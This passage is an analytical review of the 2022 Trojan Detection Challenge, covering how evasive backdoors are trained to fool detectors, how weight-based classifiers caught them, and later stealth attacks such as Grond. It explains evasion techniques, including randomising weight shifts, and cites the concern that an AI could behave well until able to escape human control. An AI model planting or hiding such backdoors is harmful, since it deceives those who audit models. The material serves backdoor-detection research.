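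It also matters which quantity the attacker keeps close to that of a clean network. Two networks with the same outputs can have very different weights, as the swapped neurons show. Networks with similar weights can also have different outputs, since the attacker is looking for a small change in weights that has a large effect on triggered images. Mazeika and colleagues used several similarity losses, but a bound on one quantity does not limit how well a detector works if it measures another.

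Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model*, prove that under mild assumptions there is a trojaned model whose outputs are very close to those of a clean one, and report that their trojaned "twin" withstood state-of-the-art detectors. Their theorem covers only outputs, so a detector could still identify the twin from its weights. It also relies on a trigger "intrinsic to the data distribution", whereas the challenge gave each network a pattern of random pixels. An attacker who can choose a convenient trigger may have an easier job than one who has to use an assigned one.

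### The direction of the changes

The distance between a trojaned network and its clean partner doesn't show the direction of the change. For example, if four clean networks have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, raising every value by 0.5 puts each trojaned network 0.5 from its partner. Raising the first and last by 0.5 and lowering the other two by 0.5 produces the same distances. The first set of changes raises the group's average from 2.5 to 3, while the second leaves it at 2.5. A detector that looks for high values would have some success with the first set and much less with the second.

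Trojans installed by the same procedure might well push many networks in the same direction, a regularity that a meta-classifier can learn but that randomness could break up. Mazeika and colleagues mention a randomisation loss as part of the full method, but they don't explain how it works, and they left it out of the evasive trojans used as the baseline for entrants to beat. The baseline scores therefore measure how well similarity and specificity work without it.

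### Making the trojan ignore other patterns

The challenge's organisers had a simple detector for trojans that are not specific. It adds random triggers to ordinary images, runs the images through the network and averages the probabilities the network gives to each class. It then calculates the entropy of this average, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Low entropy is suspicious because it means random patterns are sending many images to the same class.

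If random triggers have no effect on an accurate, confident network with ten equally common classes, each class gets 10% of the probability on average and the entropy is 3.322 bits, the maximum. If half of the random triggers set off the trojan, the target label gets 55% and every other class gets 5%, so the entropy falls to 2.42 bits. If only one in a hundred sets it off, the target label gets 10.9% and every other class gets 9.9%, so the entropy falls only to 3.321 bits. Clean networks also favour some classes slightly, which would easily hide such a small difference. The attacker can therefore defeat this detector without making the trojan perfectly specific.

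Specificity should also make trigger inversion harder, because Neural Cleanse has fewer substitute patterns to find. But searching by optimisation threatens the attacker more than testing random patterns does.

A black-and-white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, for instance, has about 33.6 million possible patterns. Two random patterns agree on about half of their pixels, and the chance that they agree on at least 20 of the 25 is only 0.2%. If the attacker draws the wrong triggers for training at random, few will closely resemble the real one. The network may then learn to ignore most patterns but still respond to those that differ from the trigger by a few pixels. Random testing would seldom find these either, but an optimiser can approach them step by step, as long as the network's outputs change a little each time the pattern gets closer. Neural Cleanse could therefore detect a trojan that passes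 the organisers' specificity test.

### How far the detectors' scores fell

Mazeika and colleagues report that their baseline detectors did substantially worse on evasive trojans than on ordinary ones. The clearest comparison comes from the challenge track where entrants submitted their own evasive trojans. The organisers set two scores for entrants to beat, one from standard trojans and one from the evasive method without its randomisation loss, both on MNIST.

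Three detectors scored each set of networks. One was MNTD, refitted on examples of the trojans under test. The other two were the specificity detector and one based on accuracy, both from the same paper as the evasive method. Even a tiny loss of accuracy can reveal a trojan. If clean networks typically vary by 0.1 percentage points and trojaned ones are on average 0.1 points worse, ranking the networks by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 76%, assuming both groups follow a normal distribution.

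The organisers recorded only the highest of the three AUROCs, which was 94.1% for the standard trojans and 73.9% for the evasive ones. If we again assume that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks would catch about 71% of the standard trojans and 23% of the evasive ones. The track also required every submission to have an average attack success rate of at least 97%, so entrants could not evade detection with trojans that barely worked.

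The 94.1% and 73.9% figures are each the highest score among the three detectors, so they may come from different detectors. The detector that did best on standard trojans could have dropped well below 73.9% on the evasive ones, while another scored about 73.9% on both. In either case, none of the three scored above 73.9% on the evasive trojans.

The poor scores from the specificity and accuracy detectors are weak evidence of transfer, because the method includes terms for specificity and normal accuracy, so those scores mostly show that the training worked as intended. The MNTD result is stronger evidence, because nothing in the evasion terms refers to MNTD's queries or classifier. MNTD was also trained on labelled examples of these trojans, yet it scored no higher than 73.9%. Refitted MNTD had scored 62% and 83% on the two kinds of MNIST trojan that Sahabandu and colleagues trained against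 it over many rounds. Resemblance to a clean partner seems to have hidden trojans from MNTD about as well as an attack aimed directly at it, although the two experiments used different networks and numbers of examples.

### Neural Cleanse and ABS

The main detection track of the challenge gives a broader but less controlled result. Its test set contained 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, from four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The networks included small convolutional networks, larger residual ones and vision transformers. Three detectors served as baselines:

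| Detector | AUROC on the evasive trojans |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% |
| MNTD | 63.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% |

Neural Cleanse and ABS are the closest to held-out detectors, because the attacker's loss includes neither and they need no training on examples. They are not fully independent of the method, since its designers knew both detectors well and specificity is an obvious way to counter trigger inversion.

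These figures have no matching scores for ordinary trojans in the same networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from evasion. Neural Cleanse is the most doubtful case, because it barely beat guessing on ordinary CIFAR-10 patch trojans in Xu and colleagues' tests. MNTD scored far above 63.4% in the same tests, but it was trained there on about 4,000 networks per dataset. The challenge supplied only 1,000 labelled networks for all four datasets together and barred entrants from training more.

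Mixing datasets can lower an AUROC too. Suppose a detector gives a trojaned MNIST network a score of 2 and a clean one a score of 1, but gives a trojaned vision transformer 20 and a clean one 10. It separates the networks perfectly within each dataset. But pooling the scores ranks the trojaned MNIST network below the clean transformer, which lowers the AUROC from 100% to 75%. If a detector's scores vary in scale across architectures, pooling would lower its AUROC this way even against ordinary trojans.

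The challenge also used modified versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS. Mazeika (2022), in another *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum post, wrote that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for a different software library and adapted ABS to run on architectures that its available version did not support. As of late October 2022, they had not yet asked the original authors to check either version. Some of the low scores, particularly those for ABS, could therefore reflect these changes.

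All three baselines date from 2019. Trigger inversion had improved by 2022, when Tao and colleagues published a scanner designed to fix the optimisation problems in Neural Cleanse, and some of the challenge's entrants used it. In their baselines for the evasive track, the organisers also compared the new method only with standard trojans, not with Tan and Shokri's attack or the direct weight edits of Hong and colleagues. The scores therefore don't show whether imitating a clean partner hides a trojan better than these older techniques.

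## Did evasive trojans in the 2022 challenge fool detectors they were not scored against?

The best of three detectors had reached an AUROC of 73.9% on the organisers' own evasive trojans. The challenge's evasive trojans track invited others to make trojans that were harder to detect, and several teams did. In a Final Round, the organisers used one team's method to make new trojaned networks and tested them against detectors that had not been used for scoring. Neural Cleanse and ABS did poorly on these networks, but new detectors from other contestants found nearly all of the trojans.

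### How the track worked

Mazeika and colleagues trained 600 clean MNIST networks and gave entrants 200 of them as examples. They kept the other 400 for scoring, half for a practice phase and half for the final ranking. Entrants also received 200 attack specifications, each with a trigger and a target label, and had to train one trojaned network to match each. According to *Tracks*, the challenge's page of rules for each contest, they could train the networks however they liked as long as the trojans worked at least 97% of the time on average.

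Entrants uploaded their finished networks to a server, which ran the three detectors. The accuracy and specificity detectors apply fixed rules, but MNTD has to learn from examples, so the server divided the submitted networks and the clean ones into five parts, trained MNTD on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Each time, MNTD was therefore trained on about 160 trojaned networks made in exactly the same way as the ones it had to detect. The entrant's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, so an entrant had to fool all three detectors to do well.

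The track did not test whether evasion carries over to an unfamiliar detector, because entrants could test their networks against the detectors used for scoring. The *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) page specifies that the server accepted five practice submissions a day from July to October 2022. In a forum post, *Test phase has started* (2022), Mazeika also reminded entrants that the starter kit contained code for scoring their own networks. A good score therefore means that the trojans beat detectors the attacker could run at will, although the server refitted one of them, MNTD, to every submission.

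### The scores

| Trojans | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |
| NJUST (second) | 52.6% |
| HRI (third) | 54.2% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |

The three winning methods reduced MNTD's performance to chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely fooled MNTD before when it could train on the trojans being tested. Sahabandu and colleagues' later min-max game did not achieve this on MNIST.

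A refitted MNTD also learns the direction of any difference between evasive and clean networks. If evasive networks consistently looked cleaner than clean ones, it would learn to treat that as a sign of a trojan, so a score near 50% is unlikely to hide such a reversal. However, MNTD had only about 320 networks to learn from in each round of training, and a larger set might have revealed a fainter difference. The 94.1% on standard trojans may not be MNTD's score, so it does not establish how well MNTD works with so few examples.

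The order of the top three means little. Even when 200 trojaned networks are indistinguishable from 200 clean ones, a detector's AUROC varies by chance, with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Scores of 52.6% and 54.2% are both within two standard errors of 50%. Each team's rank also depended on the best of up to five final submissions, which favours lucky scores. The gap of almost 20 points between third place and the organisers' baseline is much too large to be due to chance.

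### Why the score rewarded looking too clean

An AUROC of 50% is ideal for a real attacker, but aiming for it with every detector was not the best strategy in this contest. The score was the highest of three detectors' AUROCs, each of which varies by chance. If all three vary independently around 50% with a standard error of 2.9 points, the highest will average about 52.4%. If an entrant instead pushes the AUROCs of the accuracy and specificity detectors down to 30%, the score depends only on MNTD and averages 50%.

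It may not be difficult to make the two fixed detectors perform poorly. Extra training might make the trojaned networks slightly more accurate than the clean ones, so that the accuracy detector would give the clean networks higher suspicion scores. An entrant could also train trojaned networks to react to random triggers even less than clean networks do. But a defender could still detect such networks by reversing the scores.

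Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they unintentionally rewarded entrants for pushing the two fixed detectors, accuracy and specificity, below 50%. Scoring each one by its distance from 50% in either direction would have removed the incentive. They report that all the winning methods still did better than the baseline trojans after allowing for reversal, so the fixed detectors, once reversed, must have scored less than 73.9% on the winners' trojans. They do not publish the corrected scores. Di Tang's 49.3% is good evidence that MNTD did no better than chance, but the fixed detectors may still have provided useful information about the same networks.

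### Existing detectors in the Final Round

For the Final Round, the organisers made 1,000 MNIST networks, half of them with trojans, split equally between patch and blended triggers. They had planned to use the first-place team's method, and the Trojan Detection Challenge rules barred that team from winning Final Round prizes because it would have an unfair advantage. The organisers instead used the method of NJUST, which had come second, so Di Tang, who also entered the Final Round, did not have to detect his own trojans.

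The table compares the results with those of the main detection track, where the trojans came from the organisers' own evasive method.

| Detector | Detection track | Final Round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Contestants' three best | 99.98%, 99.96%, 99.5% | 100%, 100%, 99.7% |

Neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS contributed to NJUST's score, so they are the held-out detectors here. ABS did no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%, which is well above what chance would produce with 1,000 networks but too low for a defender to rely on. At face value, trojans that NJUST had developed against three detectors also evaded two others.

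It is less clear how much of this was due to NJUST's method. Mazeika and colleagues write that all three existing detectors did significantly worse in the Final Round than on the organisers' evasive trojans, and each AUROC is 13 or 14 points lower. But the detection track combined networks from four image datasets, while the Final Round used only MNIST. A proper comparison would need the detectors' scores on the organisers' MNIST networks alone.

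Scores could also change considerably without any change of method. During the practice phase, the organisers had to replace 1,000 networks because an entrant had found a loophole in them. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the replacements, which came from the same method, and a fall of 13 or 14 points is not much larger than that. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), Mazeika attributed the nine-point difference to random variation in the attack specifications, meaning that the new set happened to contain harder triggers and targets.

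The Final Round had no ordinary trojans, which would have been the best control. Xu and colleagues' tests are a rough substitute. In them, Neural Cleanse scored about 90% on ordinary MNIST patches and blended triggers. If the organisers' version worked as well on ordinary trojans, the evasive trojans lowered its score by about 30 points, which would mean that the evasion transferred substantially. The comparison is uncertain because the organisers modified both Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS could have scored 49% because the trojans evaded it or because the modified version did not work on these networks.

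A plausible reason NJUST's trojans evaded Neural Cleanse in particular is that they had to get past the specificity detector, and specificity also hinders trigger inversion. Mazeika and colleagues' survey of the contestants' methods covers detectors but not evasive trojans, so it doesn't show which part of NJUST's training helped its trojans evade Neural Cleanse.

### The contestants' detectors

The contestants' scores leave much less room for doubt. Pairing each of 500 trojaned networks with each of 500 clean ones gives 250,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 99.7% means the detector ranked about 750 pairs in the wrong order. Two teams, Di Tang and IUB, scored 100.00%, so each misranked at most a dozen pairs and possibly none. The third team, Exness, had also won the detection track with 99.98%. Exness and IUB both used detectors that examine a network's weights directly.

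Contestants in the detection track had 1,000 labelled networks, 250 from each dataset. Half of these carried trojans that the organisers had inserted in the same way as those in the test set, and the winners used the labelled networks to build new detectors. Their scores show that the organisers' evasive trojans left a consistent trace, and that around 125 trojaned examples per dataset were enough to learn it. A defender who had never seen this kind of trojan might still have missed it.

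The Final Round was a harder test because contestants received no labelled examples of NJUST's trojans. In *Final Round Dataset* (2022), Mazeika explained that the organisers wanted to see how a change in the trojans affected the detectors contestants had already developed. *Tracks* told contestants to use their earlier methods "without modification". The round lasted three days and allowed five submissions in total, and the *Detection Track* (2022) page warned that its leaderboard was not meant for developing new detectors. Even if contestants could see their scores, they could learn very little from five AUROCs about which of the 1,000 networks were trojaned.

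The contestants did have examples of similar trojans. The detection track had given them about 125 trojaned MNIST networks made with the organisers' method and as many clean ones. The Trojan Detection Challenge also let teams combine datasets from different tracks, and the two tracks on identifying target labels and triggers supplied about 250 more trojaned MNIST networks for training. According to Mazeika's post, the triggers and targets in the Final Round followed the same distribution as in the detection track. The main difference was the method of inserting the trojans.

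So the detectors had to generalise from one method of making evasive trojans to another, but not to a new dataset or an unfamiliar kind of trigger. NJUST had finished its work before the Final Round began and could not train against its rivals' private detectors. Neither side had adapted to the other, so this was close to a proper test of transfer, and NJUST's evasion failed almost completely.

Exness provides the clearest evidence, because its results are known on both sets of trojans. Its AUROC was 99.98% on the organisers' trojans and 99.7% on NJUST's. Di Tang and IUB did slightly better in the Final Round, but neither was among the top three in the detection track, so they have no published earlier scores to compare. The organisers and NJUST may have made their trojans in similar ways. *Tracks* outlined the organisers' method for every entrant, and if NJUST built on it, its trojans could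 easily have left the same kind of trace.

### Help that a real defender might not have

Contestants inspected 1,000 networks at once, and the challenge's rules let them use patterns across the whole set. For example, they could cluster the unlabelled networks or use pseudo-labelling, in which a detector labels the networks it is most confident about and then trains on those labels. If the networks fell into two clear groups of 500, the detector would only need to tell which group was trojaned. Someone who has downloaded a single network cannot use these methods. Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the Final Round's winners used them, so the winning detectors could do worse on a single network.

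A high AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold. A detector trained on the organisers' trojans might flag any network that scores above 0.6. If NJUST's trojaned networks all scored between 0.4 and 0.5 and the clean ones between 0.1 and 0.2, the AUROC would be 100%, but the detector would flag nothing. A change in how attackers insert trojans could easily shift the scores like this. The contest required only a ranking, so it did not measure how many trojans each detector would have caught at a threshold chosen beforehand.

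The ban on training additional networks had the opposite effect, because it denied entrants the thousands of examples that a real defender with enough computing power could make. Mazeika and colleagues enforced the ban mainly through trust, but they also checked the winners' code by hand. A team that had entered the evasive track could not use its own trojans as training data, although making them may have taught the team where to look.

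### The attackers did not get another turn

None of the three detectors that scored the evasive trojans examined the weights directly, so an entrant gained nothing by removing traces from the weights unless those traces also affected the network's outputs. In the Final Round, evading these detectors did not protect NJUST's trojans from detectors that read the weights. We don't know whether entrants could have evaded a weight-based detector if the server had also trained one on each submission and counted its AUROC in the score. They reduced MNTD to chance under those conditions, so they might have made progress against a weight-based detector too.

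Fewer people worked on the attack than on the defence. CodaLab, which hosted the contest, lists 66 registered participants for the evasive track and 175 for the detection track. Both figures overstate the effort, since only 70 of the 193 teams that joined the challenge submitted anything. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition, counts at most 18 teams in the detection task. With so few teams, the best attack and the best detector in the contest may both have been some way from the best possible.

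The 2023 challenge moved to large language models, and its trojan detection task was to identify the triggers in a model already known to contain trojans, so it did not continue the exchange. Other researchers have also found it difficult to test later detectors on the 2022 networks. Mazeika promised to release the correct labels after the contest, replying to the forum user rmb8 (2022) in *Full dataset release after competition close*. Another user was still asking for them in November 2023, and a year later *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* had labels only for the training networks.

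### Should anyone publish better ways to hide trojans?

A contest to build trojans that are harder to detect could help real attackers. Mazeika and colleagues compare the problem to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more capable in order to study it. They argue that the benefits far outweigh the risks, partly because researchers in this field have regularly developed defences that neutralise new attacks. The Final Round supports this, since contestants already had detectors that could find NJUST's trojans. But anyone who relied instead on the organisers' versions of Neural Cleanse, MNTD or ABS would have had little or no protection. The rules required winners to share their code with the organisers and encouraged, but did not require, public release.

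Mazeika and colleagues also argue that the challenge should help defenders prepare, because it was designed for researchers and its resources are easy to build on. Attackers can use the same resources, so this argument depends on defenders making better use of them. Their more general point doesn't depend on who benefits first. If serious trojans that nobody can detect are possible, defenders are better off knowing, because they can then work out who could carry out such an attack and look for other protections, such as controlling who trains the network.

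The organisers' remaining safeguard was to limit the evasive track to small networks that classify handwritten digits, so that nobody would produce a harmful trojan in a state-of-the-art model. This keeps the submitted networks harmless but does less to prevent the methods from spreading. The organisers had already used their own evasive method on larger networks, including vision transformers.

The small scale also limits what the results can show. Contestants detected the organisers' trojans almost perfectly in larger networks, but existing detectors still had some success against those trojans. The stronger trojans from the evasive track appeared only in five-layer MNIST networks, where each had a single target label and a trigger made of random pixels. It is unknown whether NJUST's method would have been easier or harder to detect in a larger network.

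The challenge's website also motivates the research with the concern that a future AI system might behave well until it had enough power to escape human control, and it describes trojans as the closest existing analogue to this. The analogy is weakest on the availability of labelled examples, which helped the contestants most. They had hundreds of networks with known trojans to learn from, while people inspecting a single advanced system for hidden behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted might have no labelled examples.

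## Why can a network's weights give an evasive trojan away?

Exness and IUB succeeded in the Final Round with weight analysis, which looks for trojans in a network's parameters. The parameters can reveal a trojan even though the organisers' evasive method keeps each trojaned network close to a clean one. A later paper matched the two teams' results on some of the challenge's networks with little more than a linear classifier.

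### The challenge's two weight-based detectors

According to Mazeika and colleagues, Exness, a team of three from the trading company of the same name, computed simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regressors on the lists. Typical statistics would be a layer's mean, spread, largest value and smallest value. Those four would turn a five-layer network into a list of 20 numbers, which is short enough for a regressor to learn from a few hundred networks. The statistics also stay the same when two hidden neurons swap places, so they can be compared across separately trained networks.

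The IUB team laid out a network's parameters as one long sequence and ran a deep time-series classifier directly on them. People normally use this type of model on data such as heartbeats or share prices. It can pick up patterns among neighbouring weights that a layer-wide average would lose, but Mazeika and colleagues don't describe what it found.

Summary statistics may not explain all of Exness's success. Mazeika and colleagues report that these statistics worked well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but don't mention the vision transformers that classified traffic signs. Exness also used trigger inversion. Team member Pavel Pleskov says in Exness's *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) that the team went through three solutions to the main task, finding a new one whenever rivals caught up. The Final Round is easier to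 interpret because it had only MNIST networks.

Mazeika and colleagues took these results as good news for defenders. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan "without leaving a large mark on network parameters". But even a very small mark can give the trojan away if it is the same in every trojaned network.

### Small shifts that add up

Suppose inserting a trojan raises one parameter by 0.02 times its standard deviation across clean networks. If the parameter's values are normally distributed, ranking networks by it gives an AUROC of about 50.6%, which is barely better than chance.

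Now suppose that the trojan raises 10,000 parameters by the same amount, and that they vary independently. A detector can add them up. The shifts come to 200 in total, while the random variation in the sum grows only with the square root of the number of parameters, to 100. The sum therefore rises by two standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 92%. For n parameters, the formula is

AUROC = Φ(0.02 · √n / √2)

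where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. No single weight looks odd here, and each network is still very close to its clean partner. The evidence comes from the shifts pointing the same way in every trojaned network.

An attacker can remove this evidence by giving each trojaned network its own random pattern of rises and falls in its parameters. The sum then goes up in some networks and down in others, so no fixed set of coefficients separates trojaned networks from clean ones. The random shifts still spread the parameters out slightly, but a detector that added up squared deviations would reach only 50.8% with 10,000 parameters and 58% with a million.

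The 92% also assumes that the defender knows which way each parameter moves. If they all rise, the layer's mean is enough, and a detector like Exness's could use it. If some rise and others fall, in a pattern that all the trojaned networks share, the defender has to learn 10,000 directions from examples. Suppose the defender weights each parameter by its observed difference between 125 trojaned and 125 clean networks, as many as the challenge supplied for each dataset. Chance alone makes these differences vary by about 0.13 standard deviations, much more than the true shift of 0.02, and the AUROC on new networks falls to about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, because real parameters are not independent and do not all shift equally, but they suggest why it helps to reduce a network to a few informative numbers before training a classifier.

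### A linear classifier on the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, by Todd Huster and four co-authors, tests whether a linear classifier can separate clean networks from trojaned ones using every parameter as a feature. The classifier multiplies each parameter by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Each architecture needs its own classifier, because the parameters have to correspond from one network to the next.

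Much of the testing used networks from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran a long series of detection contests. In one set of TrojAI image classifiers, Huster and colleagues found that using the average size of the weights to identify trojaned networks was no better than guessing, although one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. But when the researchers gave a standard classifier the size of each tensor separately (a tensor is one block of parameters, such as a layer's weight matrix), it labelled 64% of held-out networks correctly, so the sizes evidently held some information.

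Their own method first discards most of the parameters, since a network can have hundreds of millions. They train a small classifier on each tensor alone and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers work best on held-out networks. Otherwise, a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a normalisation layer whose 64 values are more informative. They then score each remaining weight k by how well it separates the two groups alone:

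σ_k = |AUROC_k − 0.5|

They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores, and a weight with an AUROC of 30% scores as high as one with 70%. With 250 networks, an uninformative weight's AUROC varies by nearly four points by chance, so this step favours weights that each carry a fairly strong signal and would miss most of those with an AUROC around 50.6%.

The next step is normalisation, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation to remove differences in overall scale. If all the networks started from the same public model, Huster and colleagues first subtract that model's weights, which leaves only the changes made by later training. The subtraction helps a linear classifier only in combination with the division, because by itself it moves every network by the same amount. For example, changes of (0.01, 0.02) in one network and (0.02, 0.04) in another both become (2, 4) after the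 division, so their shared pattern is visible. Skipping the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 96% to 90% in a TrojAI round on object detection, and from 97% to 90% in one on question answering.

### Sorting the weights

The challenge's networks had no common starting model, because the organisers trained the clean ones from random weights. The same hidden neuron can therefore be first in one network and fortieth in another. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting each tensor's values from smallest to largest, so (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). If a trojan gives every network one unusually large weight, sorting always puts that weight last, where a linear classifier can use it.

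Sorting the weights discards which neurons each one connects but keeps a very detailed description of how their values are distributed, so the method closely resembles Exness's summary statistics. Huster and colleagues also tried more elaborate approaches, including matching neurons across different networks, but none reliably beat sorting.

| Networks | Starting point | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
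|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, MNIST | Random weights | 54% | 87% |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 71% | 100% |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 100% | 100% |
| Challenge, GTSRB | Random weights | 44% | 90% |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Public model | 96% | 94% |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Public model | 100% | 80% |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Public model | 98% | 81% |

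On three of the challenge's four datasets, the linear classifier succeeded only when the weights were sorted. Sorting hurt performance in the TrojAI round, probably because networks that start from the same model already have their neurons in the same order, so the neurons' positions carry useful information. The 87% on MNIST is well below what contestants achieved in the Final Round, so a linear classifier on sorted weights misses some of the evidence.

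The unsorted classifier's perfect score on CIFAR-100 is puzzling because it should struggle there as well, and Huster and colleagues do not explain it. A difference that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons must either affect much of a tensor in the same way, such as by raising its average, or lie in a part of the network with a fixed order, such as the output classes. The classifier may have found something cruder than a trojan.

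### How many examples it needs, and where it fails

The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. TrojAI's ninth round covered nine combinations of language task and architecture. The classifier for each combination had only about 23 training networks, and many did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added labelled networks from the test set, the nine classifiers averaged 77%, and none scored below 60%.

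They also trained 400 networks of their own on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. With sorting, training a detector on 20 networks was enough for an AUROC above 95%. They also trained detectors on networks with one trigger and tested them on networks with the other. Detectors with sorting scored between 83% and 100%, and those without it scored between 45% and 63%. The weights therefore held evidence common to both triggers, at least when the same people had inserted both trojans in the same way.

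Larger changes can defeat the method completely. In TrojAI's thirteenth round, on object detection, the training and test networks came from different distributions and had different triggers. This made it a harder test of generalisation than the Final Round of the 2022 challenge. The main version of the detector scored 52%, and none of the six variations scored above 56%. The best rival method, which used trigger inversion, scored 93%.

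The detector was also overconfident in the thirteenth round. Huster and colleagues report that its cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.14. Answering "50%" for every network would have given 0.69. In the sixteenth round, the detector's cross-entropy was 0.69, even though its AUROC was 89%. It ranked those networks well, but its probabilities were no better overall than always answering "50%". This weakness matters most to a defender with only one suspect network.

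Size may be another obstacle. On question answering, the hardest task in the ninth round, the detector did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues think that a network with ample spare capacity can absorb a trojan without obvious signs, and suggest that defenders could avoid using networks much larger than their task requires. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, in TrojAI overall, weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex architectures.

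### The trojan, or the training that installed it?

The evidence from the challenge may be flawed. The organisers made each trojaned network by training a finished clean one further, but Mazeika and colleagues don't mention any further training for the clean networks in the dataset. If there was none, only the trojaned networks went through a second stage of training. Extra training changes the weights whether or not it installs a trojan, so a classifier with 125 examples of each kind might have learned to recognise the extra training rather than the trojan.

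This is an inference from how the organisers describe their networks, and nobody has reported testing it. A simple test would be to put clean networks through the same extra training, with every triggered image correctly labelled, and check whether the detectors flagged them. If they did, the detectors would also wrongly flag networks from the many honest suppliers who fine-tune them.

The Final Round does not settle the question, because a detector that picks up extra training would have worked just as well on NJUST's trojans if NJUST also started from clean networks.

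The flaw is less worrying because weight analysis has also detected trojans when clean and trojaned networks went through the same number of training stages. Huster and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, and in most TrojAI rounds both had been fine-tuned from the same public model. But these were ordinary trojans, whose makers had not tried to keep them close to clean networks. For evasive trojans, it remains unclear how much of the detectors' success came from the trojans themselves.

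The missing randomisation term raises a separate doubt. Mazeika and colleagues leave it out of the evasive-track baseline and don't mention it when they describe the trojans that contestants had to detect. They refer readers to the full method, so the omission isn't proof, but those trojans probably lacked the term too. The track's scoring gave NJUST little reason to add anything similar to its entry.

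If so, the winning detectors were tested only on trojans whose shifts were free to line up, as in the 92% example. Randomising the shifts reduced that figure to about 51%. A real attacker probably couldn't randomise every shift, since some of the changes have to point in particular directions to make the trigger work. The challenge therefore shows only that trojans leave a consistent mark in the weights when their makers have no reason to remove it.

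### Attacks that try to hide in the weights

Some later attacks are designed with the weights in mind. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. Nine of these defences try to repair a network by pruning suspicious neurons or fine-tuning, and each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine. Xu and Koffas attribute this to a small number of neurons that react much more strongly to the trigger than the rest, which makes those neurons easy to remove without much loss of accuracy.

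Their own attack, Grond, is designed to avoid such neurons. During training, it repeatedly finds neurons that have become unusually sensitive and resets their weights to the layer's average, so the trojan has to spread over many neurons. Its trigger is a faint pattern computed to push images towards the target class, so the network has less to learn. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after pruning was 92% for Grond and 34% for an ordinary patch trojan. After fine-tuning, the figures were 93% and 30%. Even when Xu and Koffas used the real trigger to choose which neurons to prune, they could not remove the trojan without reducing accuracy on clean images.

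Resisting repair is different from escaping detection, and they tested detection separately. They trained 60 trojaned networks, 20 at each of three levels of data poisoning, and ran five model-level detectors on them:

| Detector | Trojaned networks flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 11 |
| Neural Cleanse | 8 |
| TABOR | 7 |
| FeatureRE | 0 |
| Unicorn | 0 |

All five use trigger inversion. FeatureRE searches for triggers by their effect on hidden-layer activity, Unicorn extends the search to several kinds of trigger, and BTI-DBF trains a generator to produce candidate triggers. The table has no comparable counts for ordinary trojans or clean networks, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to Grond. Unicorn's zero is especially weak evidence, because Xu and Koffas found that Unicorn tends to report every class as a target even in clean networks.

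None of the five is a classifier trained on the weights of labelled networks. Xu and Koffas describe Grond's weights as hard to distinguish from clean ones, but they base this on the behaviour of individual neurons and on how little the repair methods change them. Neither Exness's detector nor a linear classifier relies on any neuron standing out. Spreading a trojan across thousands of weights would not hide it from them if the weights shifted in the same way in every network. Grond might also leave a new trace, since neurons reset to the same average could end up with unusually similar weights. Training a linear classifier on a few hundred Grond networks and as many clean ones would directly test both possibilities.

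In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that attackers demonstrate stealth with improvised measures or against a few named defences. They offer a mathematical guarantee for their own attack, but their experiments use Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn, so they leave out trained weight classifiers too.

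## Do evasive trojans hide their target label and trigger?

A classifier trained on weights can flag a network without showing what its trojan does. If the network is easy to replace, the defender can discard it without learning more. Otherwise, the target label shows what the attacker wanted and, if the network is already in service, which past outputs to check. The trigger is even more useful, because a defender who has it can screen incoming images for it or train the network further on triggered images with their correct labels. A working trigger also helps to rule out a false alarm, since a small pattern that sends almost every image to one class is stronger evidence of a trojan than a high suspicion score.

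### How detectors guess the label and the trigger

Detectors that use trigger inversion also produce guesses at the target label and the trigger. Neural Cleanse guesses that the target label is the class with the smallest pattern, and it uses that pattern's mask to guess the trigger's position. ABS guesses that the target label is the class whose score the suspect neuron raises, and it uses inversion to guess the trigger's pattern.

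*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022) describes a search that starts from a single image. It looks for a change that moves the image to a chosen class, then applies the same change to other images. If the change is a working trigger, nearly all of them end up in one class, and the entropy of their labels is low:

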